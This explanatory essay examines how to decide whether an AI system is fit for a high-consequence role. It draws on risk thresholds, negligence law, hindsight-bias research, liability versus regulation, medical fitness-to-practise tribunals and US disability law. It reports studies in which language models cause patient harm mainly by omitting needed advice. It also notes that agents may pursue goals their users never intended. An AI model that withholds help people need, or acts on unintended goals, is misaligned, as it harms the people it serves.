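# Deciding whether an AI system is fit for a role where failure is costly

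## What does it mean for a system to be fit for a role?

A person or system is fit for a role if they can do the job without creating more risk than is acceptable. Doctors judge whether pilots and lorry drivers are fit, employers judge applicants for dangerous work, and engineers judge brakes and reactor controls. AI systems now need the same kind of judgement, because doctors, companies and public bodies already use them for work in which a mistake can injure people. The judgement is made before the system starts work, so it relies on an estimate of future failures.

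A role is a defined job, including its tasks, setting, powers and safeguards. Drafting discharge letters for a doctor to read and sign is a different role from sending them to patients without a doctor reading them, even if the software is identical, and a system may be fit for the first but not the second. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for regulating AI through budgets of permitted risk, makes the same point in formal terms, stating that a model's risk is not fixed and may change with the data, computing resources or deployment conditions. A high-consequence role is one in which a single failure can cause death, serious injury or a comparably grave loss.

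### Risk and its parts

A failure is an event in which the system does something the role forbids or leaves undone something the role requires. Whoever judges fitness has to specify it. A hospital can count wrong doses that reach a patient, but it cannot count "errors" until it decides which ones matter. Three quantities then describe the failure:

- Severity is how bad the harm is if the failure occurs.
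- The failure rate is the probability of the failure per task, per hour or per year.
- Exposure is how often, or for how long, the system is in a position to cause the harm.

Exposure is easy to forget when a developer reports only a failure rate. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that the number of accidents, such as cases of bad health advice, probably grows with the number of users. A model whose failure rate stays the same can therefore do more harm each year if more people use it.

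Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The EU's AI Act defines it in much the same way (European Commission, *Article 3*). A hazard is only a source of danger. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrate the difference with the ocean, which is the same hazard for everyone but much riskier to cross in a rowboat than in a large liner. The liner's risk is small because it has more safeguards, which in their account can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero.

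For a single kind of failure, multiplying the three quantities gives the expected harm:

expected harm per year = failure rate per task × tasks per year × severity per failure

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter version for AI agents, which act through software tools as well as answering questions. It multiplies the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the expected severity when it does. The result is harm per task, which can be multiplied by exposure to get harm per year.

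Suppose that one system fails once in 10,000 tasks and performs 100,000 tasks a year. It fails ten times a year wherever it works.

| Role | Failure | Severity | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts office | Misfiled invoice | $50 of a clerk's time | $500 |
| Hospital pharmacy | Wrong dose reaches a patient | 1 death per 20 failures | 0.5 deaths |
| Chemical plant control room | System suppresses a genuine alarm | 1 explosion per 1,000 failures, killing 50 | 0.5 deaths |

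The failure rate is the same in all three rows. Most accounts offices would accept $500 a year without much discussion, but a hospital would need a very good reason to knowingly take on a new source of one death every two years, such as an existing process that kills more.

### Converting rates

Failure rates can be given per task, per hour or per year, and two systems can't be ranked by them until the units match. Suppose one alarm system fails once in 100,000 decisions and another fails once in 1,000 hours. If the first makes 50 decisions an hour, it fails once in 2,000 hours, which makes it twice as good as the second, not a hundred times better as it would seem from comparing 100,000 with 1,000. Over a year of continuous running (8,760 hours), the first fails about 4.4 times and the second about 8.8 times.

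Published error rates for medical AI need the same treatment. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from clinical notes written by language models. They found hallucinations (statements with no basis in the original record) in 1.47% of sentences and judged 44% of those significant, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or care. That comes to about 0.65% of all sentences. If a note has 20 sentences and a clinic produces 30 notes a day (assumed figures, not from the study), there would be 0.13 significant hallucinations per note, or nearly four a day.

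If each task fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n tasks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. By this formula, about 12% of notes, or one in eight, would contain at least one such error. Errors may well cluster in difficult notes, in which case fewer notes would contain errors, but those notes would contain more of them and the daily total would not change. That total counts errors in drafts, and how many reach a patient depends on whether a clinician reads the draft and catches them. The study also pooled 18 experimental configurations, so 1.47% is not the rate of any one product.

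### Capability, accuracy and good intentions

A system is capable if it can do the task at all. A system must be capable to be fit for a role, but a capable system may still fail too often or too badly. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on the same tasks, which covered general research work and simulated airline customer service. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it on another run. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, much less than accuracy did. The evidence is narrow, since the customer service part had just 26 tasks and neither set resembles work in a control room. Still, models from all three developers tested were less reliable than their capability would suggest. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be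 a useful assistant and yet unacceptable when it works alone.

Average accuracy doesn't measure how severe the errors are. Two systems can both be right 99% of the time even if one's errors are spelling mistakes and the other's are overdoses. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes agent failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it in could give a good score to an agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of cases.

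AI systems that do well on tests of medical knowledge can still give advice that could severely harm patients. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on 1,100 tasks drawn from consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. Following the worst performer's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 24.6% of cases. This figure is based on experts' ratings of potential harm, not on observed injuries. Few studies assess even potential harm. In a review cited by *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, Bednarczyk and colleagues found that only one of 30 studies of medical summarisation analysed the risk to patients from the models' errors.

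For software, good intentions usually means that the developer trained the system to avoid doing harm. A system trained this way can say almost nothing harmful and still fail a patient by leaving out help they need. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six language models on clinical scenarios, separately for harm from what they stated and harm from what they left out. The two models that the study had ranked in advance as most safety-trained, Opus and GPT-5.2, scored 0.16 and 0.09 for harmful statements but 0.79 and 1.13 for harmful omissions. These scores do not show that safety training causes omissions, since Opus had the lowest omission score of the six, and Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked lower on safety training, had the highest at 2.28. Opus also did the scoring, so its own result deserves some caution. In *First, do NOHARM*, omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors.

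A reliable system also needs good aims to be fit for a role. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent can be consistent and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended.

### Three kinds of threshold

A fitness threshold is the level of risk above which a person or system may not fill a role. It comes in three forms, all of which other industries used before anyone applied them to AI.

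An absolute threshold sets the maximum risk allowed. In an example for personnel from Haugen and Rausand's *Risk acceptance criteria*, no individual may face a risk above 1 in 1,000 per year, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year is negligible. Between those two levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk as far as is practicable.

Under a comparative threshold, a system may pose no more risk than a chosen person, team or other system, called the comparator. In France, for example, a new transport system, such as a railway, must be at least as safe overall as any equivalent existing system.

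A marginal threshold limits how much risk a new system may add. Germany has used one for transport. Its baseline is the yearly risk of death from technological causes among children aged 5 to 15, the age group with the lowest risk. That risk is 2 in 10,000, and a new system may add at most 1 in 100,000.

The same system can pass one of these thresholds and fail another. Suppose the pharmacy system above, with 0.5 expected deaths a year, could replace staff who cause 0.8. It passes a comparative threshold but fails an absolute limit of 0.1. Whether it passes a marginal threshold depends on the role. If it replaces the staff, risk falls by 0.3 deaths a year, but if it handles extra orders that the pharmacy would otherwise have turned away, risk rises by 0.5.

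An absolute threshold is hard to apply when the harm is rare, because it requires an estimate of total risk. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the system with the existing process when the true outcomes are late, costly or unknowable. This is often the only workable option, but any flaws in the existing process become part of the standard, and people may regard an old process as safe only by convention.

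Marginal thresholds depend heavily on the baseline. AI developers use "marginal risk" loosely, for almost any difference from a reference point, and Williams and colleagues list four that they use: human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. If the baseline rises with each release, small permitted increases add up. Ten new systems that each used the full German allowance would together add a risk of 1 in 10,000, half of the original baseline, even though each passed its own test. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* raises this concern about developers who compare a new model with the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

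### The two errors and the limit they imply

Whoever applies a threshold may clear an unfit system or exclude a fit one. Clearing an unfit system harms patients, workers and bystanders, who usually had no say in the decision. If a fit system is excluded, its developer and would-be buyer lose money, and the people it would have served better than the present arrangement does are also worse off. In the pharmacy example, keeping the safer system out leads to 0.3 more deaths a year. Nobody can name the people who die for that reason, so these deaths probably get less attention than they should.

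How much doubt a decision-maker can tolerate depends on how bad it is to clear an unfit system relative to excluding a fit one. Let p be the probability that the system is unfit, and let the first mistake be k times as bad as the second. Clearing the system then has an expected loss of p × k, and excluding it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so excluding it is better whenever p is greater than 1/(1 + k).

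Medical statisticians use the same reasoning in decision curve analysis. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would agree to a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, since 1/(1 + 4) is 20%. If clearing an unfit AI system is 99 times as bad as excluding a fit one, the highest acceptable chance that a system is unfit is 1%. If it is 9,999 times as bad, the limit is 1 in 10,000.

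The permitted failure rate shrinks in the same way. Suppose the hospital will accept 0.01 expected deaths a year from its 100,000 pharmacy tasks. If one failure in 20 causes a death, the system may fail at most once in 500,000 tasks. If every failure did, the limit would be once in 10 million. Aviation engineers already sort failures by severity and assign explicit probabilities to each class.

### Why expected harm may not settle the matter

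The pharmacy and the control room in the table have the same expected harm, half a death a year. The pharmacy loses one patient every two years, while the plant loses 50 people at once, on average once a century. Kaplan and Garrick object to the phrase "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent small loss. They prefer "probability and consequence", and describe risk as a full list of scenarios, each with its likelihood and its damage, including a category for scenarios that nobody has thought of. *CENTRY* defines AI risk as expected harm over a stated period, which is simpler to regulate but discards the information about individual scenarios.

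Some regulators do treat the two cases differently. Haugen and Rausand report that Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The control room's explosion, at 1 in 100 per year, is fifty times that limit. At the limit, an accident that kills 50 people would cause only 0.01 expected deaths a year, far fewer than the pharmacy causes.

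The plant is treated more strictly partly because its estimate is much less trustworthy. The hospital can check its estimate against a few years of records. The plant's estimate depends on a guess that one suppressed alarm in 1,000 ends in an explosion. If the true rate is one in 100, expected deaths rise to five a year, and several years without an explosion would not reveal the error. Viscusi and Zeckhauser, in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, add that catastrophes tend to include extreme outliers, so their size is as hard to predict as their timing. Haugen and Rausand observe that the average loss never occurs, because there is either an accident, typically with very large losses, or no accident. They conclude that it may be necessary to consider the maximum loss too.

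Uncertainty about rare events is a good enough reason to give a role with a catastrophic worst case a separate limit on how often that worst case may occur, alongside the limit on expected harm. There is a serious argument against the separate limit. If every death counts equally, spending money to prevent one expected death in an explosion, when it could have prevented two in the pharmacy, means one more expected death. Viscusi and Zeckhauser themselves hold that eliminating a source of catastrophe is often undesirable, even where it is possible. No calculation decides between these views, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) acknowledges that the choice of acceptance criterion may reflect an ethical position, such as a concern for total welfare or for fairness.

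## Why judge fitness before a failure instead of after one?

A decision-maker can judge a system retrospectively, by whether its past conduct was faulty or caused harm, or prospectively, by what is likely to happen if it fills the role. The two tests usually agree, because a bad record tends to predict further problems. When they disagree, only the prospective test protects the people whom the next failure would injure.

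Suppose a hospital is considering two systems for its pharmacy. System A has processed 200,000 orders without a wrong dose, but its developer knows that it reads micrograms as milligrams in 1 of every 100 orders from a certain brand of infusion pump. The hospital has never used that brand but will install it next spring. System B gave a newborn an overdose two years ago because it rounded very small doses up. Its developer rewrote the calculation, reran every newborn order on file and found no more errors.

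A retrospective test passes A and fails B, and a prospective test probably does the reverse. If the new pumps generate 2,000 orders a year, A will make about 20 dosing errors a year, each off by a factor of 1,000. A's clean record isn't evidence against this, because none of the 200,000 orders in it came from the new pumps.

B's old failure still matters because the developer's tests missed a serious fault and may have missed others, and because the repair may not have worked. If B used to fail on 1 in 10,000 newborn orders and there is a 5% chance that the repair did nothing, the expected failure rate from that fault is 1 in 200,000. A past record is evidence of whether a system is fit for a new role, and it is stronger evidence when the new role closely resembles the old one.

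### The negligence formula

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they carelessly cause. Courts apply it after an injury, but its central calculation concerns the risk as it stood beforehand. Judge Learned Hand (1947) set out that calculation in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a dispute over a barge that sank in New York Harbor. The barge broke loose from its pier, drifted into a tanker and began to leak. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the attendant had left 21 hours before the barge broke loose.

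Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner would be liable if B was less than P × L. Hand put no numbers into the formula, and he ruled only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours and so had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

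Precautions rarely remove a risk entirely, so P is best read as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability. Suppose a pharmacist could recheck all 100,000 orders in the earlier hospital example for $500,000 a year and catch 80% of the errors. Without the recheck, the system causes 0.5 expected deaths a year, so the recheck would prevent 0.4. If the court values the loss from one death at $5 million, the recheck is worth $2 million a year, four times its cost, and a hospital that skips it is negligent.

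The hospital could do this calculation before it installs anything. A court does it only after an injury, because the claimant must prove that the defendant breached a duty of care and that the breach caused damage. If a hospital runs System A with the new pumps for ten months and, by luck, nobody is injured, it owes no damages for those months.

A hospital can take every worthwhile precaution and still run a system whose remaining risk is above the fitness threshold. The formula covers this case only if leaving the system out of the role counts as a precaution, with the lost benefits weighed against it.

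### What hindsight does to the estimate

A court is supposed to use the probability of an accident as it looked beforehand. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can do this. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city that had built a drawbridge. An operator on duty through the winter could raise the bridge if debris threatened to dam the river. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. Witnesses said the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the bridge.

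One group heard this as a planning meeting and decided whether to hire the operator. The others heard it as a trial, in which the city had not hired an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. They had to decide whether the city was liable, using only what the city knew before the flood. The judge also warned some of them about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events could have turned out differently.

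| Group | Decision in favour of the precaution | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Hire the operator | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Hindsight | City liable for not hiring | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Hindsight with warning | City liable for not hiring | 14 of 25 (56%) |

Most people who knew about the flood condemned a choice that three quarters of the foresight group had made, and the warning made almost no difference. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The participants were students who decided alone instead of deliberating as a real jury would, and nobody told the trial groups that the claimant bears the burden of proof. Those who favoured the precaution gave similar average estimates of the flood's probability in foresight (16%) and in hindsight (18%), so some may have decided on liability first and chosen a number to fit. That would be closer to what *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*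 calls outcome bias, the assumption that whoever caused an accident must have been careless.

The experiment also can't show which group was right about the river. Kamin and Rachlinski allow that people may underestimate dangers that haven't happened yet, which they call a foresight bias. If so, the planning group was too relaxed, and officials who assess an AI system before release could make the same mistake.

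It is sometimes right to learn from an accident. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, argues that an outcome may be evidence of how likely it was beforehand, and finds that courts handle such evidence inconsistently. Suppose an engineer thinks a new bridge's yearly chance of flooding is equally likely to be 2% or 14%. Her estimate is 8%, below the 10% at which an operator is worth hiring. If the bridge floods in its first winter, the odds become seven to one that the yearly chance is 14%, and her estimate rises to 12.5%. The city should now hire an operator, although it was not negligent to go without one before the flood.

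A prospective test can use everything known today, including the fact that a flood has happened, whereas a court judging negligence has to disregard the flood, which people find very hard. Pelled finds in *Tort Liability, Court Errors and Rational Hindsight Bias* that counting the accident as evidence of fault can worsen excessive caution where precautions are not very effective.

### When regulation should come before liability

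Even an unbiased court would act only after someone had suffered harm. The threat of a lawsuit may still make people careful in advance, and if it did so reliably, nobody would need to approve a system before use. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984) identifies four factors that decide whether liability or prior regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether anyone is likely to sue, and how much liability and regulation each cost to administer.

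The second and third factors weaken the threat of a lawsuit in a way that Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put into a formula. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm. Society does best when a company minimises x + p(x) × h. A company with assets y that faces a probability q of being sued will instead minimise

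x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller)

Suppose an AI company has $5 million, could cause $100 million of harm, and has a 50% chance of being sued if it does. It will behave as if the harm were $2.5 million. If a precaution costs $1 million and lowers the probability of the accident by five percentage points, the company will skip it, because the precaution would save society $5 million in expected harm but the company only $125,000.

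**Knowledge of the risk** favours liability when the company knows more than the regulator, as it usually does in AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that developers have much better access to information and expertise than regulators, and that some of what they know is hard to pass on. In Shavell's model, a regulator who lacks information about each company's risk must set one standard for everyone, so low-risk companies have to take too much care and high-risk companies may take too little. That is a good reason to judge a system for a particular role. But a hospital that deploys a system often knows less about it than the developer does, and sees only its own failures. An extension of the model shows that regulation can correct deployers if they underestimate a danger, as when a regulator can see it across many hospitals.

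**Ability to pay.** The threat of damages does less to make a company careful if the company couldn't pay them. A large hospital group can probably pay damages for one death, but a small software company can't pay for an explosion that kills 50 people. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds this problem in AI legal services, which early-stage companies with limited funds often provide. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence of the problem, and others in which compulsory insurance improved outcomes. An insurer that will have to pay has a reason to assess the system before it starts work, but this helps only if the insurer can see how careful its customer is.

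**Likelihood of suit.** Shavell notes that victims may not sue when a harm is hard to trace or spread over many people, as health and environmental harms can be. Harms from AI advice can also be hard to trace. In *First, do NOHARM*, most of the severe errors were omissions, and a patient who never hears about a test they needed may not know that anything went wrong. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) adds that AI harms may appear long after their cause. In legal services, contracts often limit the provider's liability, and proving a case may cost more than the case is worth.

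The European Union is about to make it easier to sue software producers. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), member states have until December 2026 to adopt rules that treat software as a product. The rules make producers liable for defects without proof of carelessness, including defects that arise when a system learns after deployment. Courts will presume a defect if the claimant shows damage and the producer withholds technical evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose.

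**Administrative cost.** Liability has an advantage because most of its costs arise only when someone is hurt, whereas a regulator must also examine safe systems. But lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate victims. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that roughly 50% of US tort awards reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under an administrative scheme for vaccine injuries.

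These factors make the case for prior approval stronger in some of the three roles described earlier than in others. An accounts office can see a misfiled invoice, and a supplier can pay the $50, so prior approval would waste money. The chemical plant needs approval first, because its supplier probably could not pay for an explosion. The pharmacy is a harder case because the hospital can pay. Prior review seems justified there too, since some patients will never learn that a wrong dose harmed them, and the recheck in the negligence example costs far less than the deaths it would prevent. Shavell concludes that significant hazards to health or the environment should be regulated directly, and his model generally favours using regulation and liability together.

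### Fitness to practise

British regulators of health professionals have long applied a forward-looking test to people who have already done something wrong. They can restrict a doctor's work only if the doctor's "fitness to practise" is impaired as of the date of the hearing. In *General Medical Council v Professor Sir Roy Meadow, Attorney General* (2006), a case about a doctor's expert evidence in a criminal trial, the Court of Appeal held that these proceedings exist to protect the public from unfit practitioners, not to punish past misdoings. A panel looks "forward not back", though it has to consider past conduct to make its prediction.

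The difference between having failed and being unfit decided the case of an anaesthetist named Cohen. He knew that a patient facing major surgery had recently had a stroke, but he did not discuss it with the patient or carry out a proper neurological examination, and he kept poor records. He admitted most of this. A panel found his fitness impaired and put conditions on his registration. On appeal, Mr Justice Silber (2008), in *Cohen v General Medical Council*, stressed that panels have separate tasks at three stages: finding the facts, deciding whether fitness is impaired, and choosing a sanction. He held that the failings were real but the panel had been wrong to find impairment.

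Panels now commonly consider whether the failing is easy to remedy, whether the person has remedied it, and how likely they are to repeat it. NISCC's *Guidance for Committees on Remediation* (2016), which covers social care workers in Northern Ireland, includes all three questions. Panels also consider insight, meaning whether the person accepts and understands what went wrong. The NMC, which regulates nurses and midwives, warns panels in its guidance that culture and communication style can affect how someone expresses insight or apologises. It also notes that lapses in clinical skill are easier to address than some other concerns.

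Medical tribunals have worked under new guidance since 24 November 2025. To choose a sanction, they start by rating the "current and ongoing risk" as low, medium or high, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. Each rating points to a range of sanctions, and tribunals must justify any departure from that range, according to barristers at 2 Hare Court (2025). Under the draft guidance, insight and remediation could change the risk rating but not the rating of how serious the doctor's actions were (2 Hare Court, 2024).

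The British test covers past conduct as well as future risk. HCPTS's *Finding impairment* (2025), a note for tribunals that hear cases about paramedics, physiotherapists and similar professionals, uses a formula associated with the *Grant* case, under which panels consider whether a person has acted dishonestly "in the past and/or is liable in the future" to do so. The HCPC, which regulates those professions, tells panels that they cannot find a person unimpaired simply because that person has learned their lesson, since panels must also uphold standards and public confidence. A finding of impairment may deter other professionals. Suspending software could likewise deter developers, but it would not make the software safer.

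The questions about remedy and repetition transfer well to AI. System B's developer found the cause, repaired it and tested for repetition, as a tribunal would want a doctor to. A doctor's reflections are useful evidence because the same doctor will treat the next patient, but insight into an AI system's failure has to come from the developer, because a language model can produce a convincing apology unrelated to why it failed. Fitness-to-practise hearings would not help with System A, since they normally begin with a complaint. Doctors face examinations and licensing before they treat a patient alone, and an AI system needs an equivalent.

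### Negligent hiring

Employers also judge in advance whether people are fit for a role, and courts sometimes review those judgements afterwards. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes negligent hiring as selecting someone who was likely to harm others and putting them in a position to do it. In its example, a store manager hires a known heavy drinker to make deliveries, the driver assaults customers in their homes, and the manager is liable for hiring the driver. Negligent supervision is a failure to train or oversee a worker. Vicarious liability holds an employer liable for a worker's wrongdoing because of their relationship, even if the employer chose and supervised the worker carefully.

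In a negligent hiring case, a court thus decides after the harm whether the employer's judgement was sound beforehand. The analogy is close if the hospital knew about System A's fault with the new pumps and installed the system anyway. If it did not know, the case would depend on whether a reasonable check would have revealed the fault. A hospital that assesses a system properly before using it should have fewer failures, and a better defence when one occurs.

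Legal scholars have begun to adapt these doctrines to AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses the law on human agents as a guide, without claiming that it applies directly to software, and suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that responsibility has to shift to these people because an AI agent cannot owe duties, such as the loyalty and care that a human agent owes to the person they act for.

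The analogy weakens when a developer updates the model. An employer who checks a driver's history learns about the same person who will do the driving. But an update can replace the system a hospital assessed with one that behaves differently, so the hospital would have to repeat at least part of its assessment.

### Speculation, delay and excessive caution

Tests before deployment can miss rare failures, and an official could exclude a system on a hunch. A critic could also object that these tests punish people and companies for harm that may never happen. But the negligence formula needs the same uncertain probability, and a court has to estimate it after learning the outcome. Waiting for certainty would mean waiting for an accident, as a court observed in a bus driver's case. A prospective test differs from a hunch because the official has to name the failure, explain how it would occur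 and estimate how often. An official can do this for the fault in System A, but not for a general unease about AI.

A six-month delay to review the pharmacy system that would prevent 0.3 deaths a year results in 0.15 additional expected deaths. If an unfit system would cause three extra deaths before anyone noticed and removed it, and the review would certainly catch it, then clearing an unfit system is 20 times as bad as delaying a fit one. By the formula 1/(1 + k), with k = 20, the review is worthwhile if the chance that the system is unfit is above about 5%. A new system with no record in hospitals could easily exceed that, but a minor update to a proven one might not, so it makes little sense to give both the same review.

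Officials may be too cautious because the public blames them for deaths caused by what they approve, but seldom for deaths that approval would have prevented. In Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment, participants judging in advance were much less cautious than those judging afterwards, which gives some reason to doubt that judging in advance itself causes excessive caution. Unlike real officials, though, the participants had no careers at stake. Kamin and Rachlinski also argue that hindsight bias leads potential defendants to spend more on precautions than the risk justifies.

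Combining regulation with liability may limit over-caution. In Shavell's model, the regulator can usually set a lower standard when companies also face liability, because the companies that pose more risk will take extra care to avoid paying damages. The regulator has to keep the full standard where a company has too little money to pay damages or its victims are unlikely to sue, for instance because they cannot trace their injuries.

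## When does the law allow a person to be excluded from a job as too risky?

Employers sometimes turn people away for fear of a future accident. A train conductor who has had a stroke may collapse beside a moving train, or may work safely until retirement. The employer could underestimate the risk and let someone get hurt, or overestimate it and deny a capable person the job. Disability law handles this choice with a test of future risk, which US courts have applied to workers for almost forty years.

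An employer in the United States may exclude a person with a disability from a job if that person poses a "direct threat". Congress defined this in the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) as a significant risk to the health or safety of others that no reasonable accommodation can eliminate. An accommodation is a change to the job or its conditions that lets the person do the work, such as dropping a minor duty.

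### How the test developed

The test began with the case of Gene Arline, a schoolteacher whose long-dormant tuberculosis became active again after she had taught for more than a decade. Ehemann (2026), in *An “Affirmative” Change to the ADA’s Title I Direct Threat Defense*, recounts that the school board dismissed her and that she sued under an earlier law, which covered only federally funded programmes. In *School Board of Nassau County v. Arline* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a person who poses a significant risk of infecting others is not qualified for the job. But the school board could not simply assume that Arline posed such a risk, so the Court sent the case back for the trial court to make findings, based on reasonable medical judgements, about the nature of the risk, how long it would last, how severe the harm could be and how likely she was to infect anyone. Three years later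 Congress wrote the test into the ADA, which also covers private employers, and extended it to disabilities other than contagious diseases.

In *Bragdon v. Abbott* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a dentist's belief that treating a patient was dangerous would not protect him from liability, even if it was sincere. The patient, Sidney Abbott, had HIV but no symptoms when she went to him in 1994. He refused to fill her cavity in his office and offered to do it in a hospital, where she would have had to pay for the use of the facilities. The Court said he had to judge the risk by the scientific information available to his profession, and he had no evidence that a hospital would be safer. The case was about businesses that serve the public, but courts often use its reasoning in employment cases too.

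The ADA mentions only threats to other people. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ADA's employment rules, added threats to the worker. Mario Echazabal, who worked for contractors at a Chevron oil refinery, challenged that addition after Chevron refused to hire him because its doctors said toxins at the refinery would make his liver disease worse. In *Chevron v. Echazabal* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld the EEOC's rule, so an employer may exclude a worker who is willing to take the risk. Ehemann quotes the National Council on Disability's objection that the rule invites paternalistic guesswork by employers and their doctors. The Court answered that the employer must show a specific risk to the particular worker.

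### Applying the test

The EEOC describes how to apply the test in the *Appendix to 29 CFR Part 1630*, its guidance on the ADA regulations. Together, the guidance and the regulations give an employer five things to do:

1. Name the specific risk. For a physical disability, this means identifying the aspect of it that could cause harm, and for a mental or emotional disability, the behaviour that could.
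2. Consider four factors: how long the risk will last, the nature and severity of the potential harm, how likely the harm is, and how imminent it is.
3. Assess whether this person can safely perform the essential functions of the job at present. This is the individualised assessment.
4. Rely on a reasonable medical judgement that uses current medical knowledge or the best available objective evidence. The worker's own account and experience in similar jobs can count as evidence, but stereotypes and irrational fears cannot.
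5. Look for a reasonable accommodation that would eliminate the risk or reduce it to an acceptable level. An employer can refuse an accommodation that would cause undue hardship, meaning significant difficulty or expense for a business of its size and means.

The guidance gives the example of a carpenter who often loses consciousness without warning because of narcolepsy. An employer need not hire him to use power saws if no accommodation would reduce the danger. But a law firm may not reject an applicant with a history of mental illness out of a general worry that the stress of trying to become a partner might cause a relapse. The carpenter's employer, by contrast, can explain how the injury would happen.

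What an employer can do about a real risk is limited by how long the risk will last and how soon it will arise. If a worker will be infectious for six weeks, the employer has a reason to keep them at home for that period, but not to dismiss them. If a disease may weaken someone's grip in ten years, they can still do the job now.

The outcome of a case can depend on what the applicant's risk is compared with. Steven Bradley, who has cerebral palsy and uses crutches or a wheelchair, applied to work in a Wal-Mart store. Wal-Mart did not hire him and later argued that he would have endangered himself or customers. Ehemann reports that the appeals court found Wal-Mart had failed to explain why Bradley's wheelchair would be more dangerous than the wheelchairs its customers used in the same aisles. The company eventually paid him $300,000.

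### Who has to prove the risk

When the evidence is unclear, the side with the burden of proof loses. Federal appeals courts, each covering a region of the country, disagree about which side has that burden. Ehemann sorts the courts as follows.

| Who must prove the case on direct threat | Appeals courts (circuits) |
|---|---|
| The employer | Second, Seventh, Eighth, Ninth |
| The worker | Eleventh |
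| The worker if the job's essential functions affect the safety of others, otherwise the employer | First, Tenth |
| Undecided | Third, Fourth, Fifth, Sixth, D.C. |

If a jury cannot tell whether an employer's assessment had a sound medical basis, the worker should win in Chicago (Seventh Circuit) and lose in Atlanta (Eleventh Circuit). Ehemann thinks the Ninth Circuit's decisions are less clear than they appear in the table.

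The case for making the employer prove that a worker is a direct threat is that Congress put the rule under the heading "Defenses", and defendants normally have to prove a defence. The employer also knows more about the job and has to look for accommodations anyway. The case for making the worker prove that they are not a threat goes back to *Arline*, where the Supreme Court treated a dangerous worker as unqualified. Workers who sue must prove that they are qualified. The First Circuit adds that in some jobs, such as caring for vulnerable people, doing the work badly puts others in danger. It doubts that Congress meant workers in those jobs to have less to prove than workers in jobs without that danger.

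The argument for placing the burden of proof on the employer seems stronger to methodical readers of the statute. Placing it there also means that a worker doesn't have to prove that no part of the job is too risky for them to do.

 Plaintiffs rarely have the money to commission such proof, as Ehemann points out.

An employer that has the burden of proof can still win after a jury finds that it treated a worker differently because of a disability. In *Baldwin v. Union Pacific Railroad Co*, heard in the U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska, the jury found for the worker on his discrimination claim but accepted the railroad's direct-threat defence.

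### How likely is "significant"?

Under the EEOC's guidance, an employer can exclude someone as too risky only if the risk is significant, meaning a "high probability" of substantial harm. A slightly increased risk is not enough. Read literally, the "high probability" standard would force a railroad to employ a conductor with a 10% chance each year of blacking out beside a moving train, since 10% is not a high probability in the ordinary sense.

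Courts consider both how likely an accident is and how severe the harm would be. Judge Higginbotham (2000), in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Exxon Corporation*, wrote that a probability of an accident that is tolerable in an ordinary job might be intolerable in one involving atomic reactors. The EEOC seems to agree. Its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2026), which supports a worker in a case against Union Pacific, quotes the "high probability" standard but concedes that a low-probability risk may be significant if the harm is severe enough.

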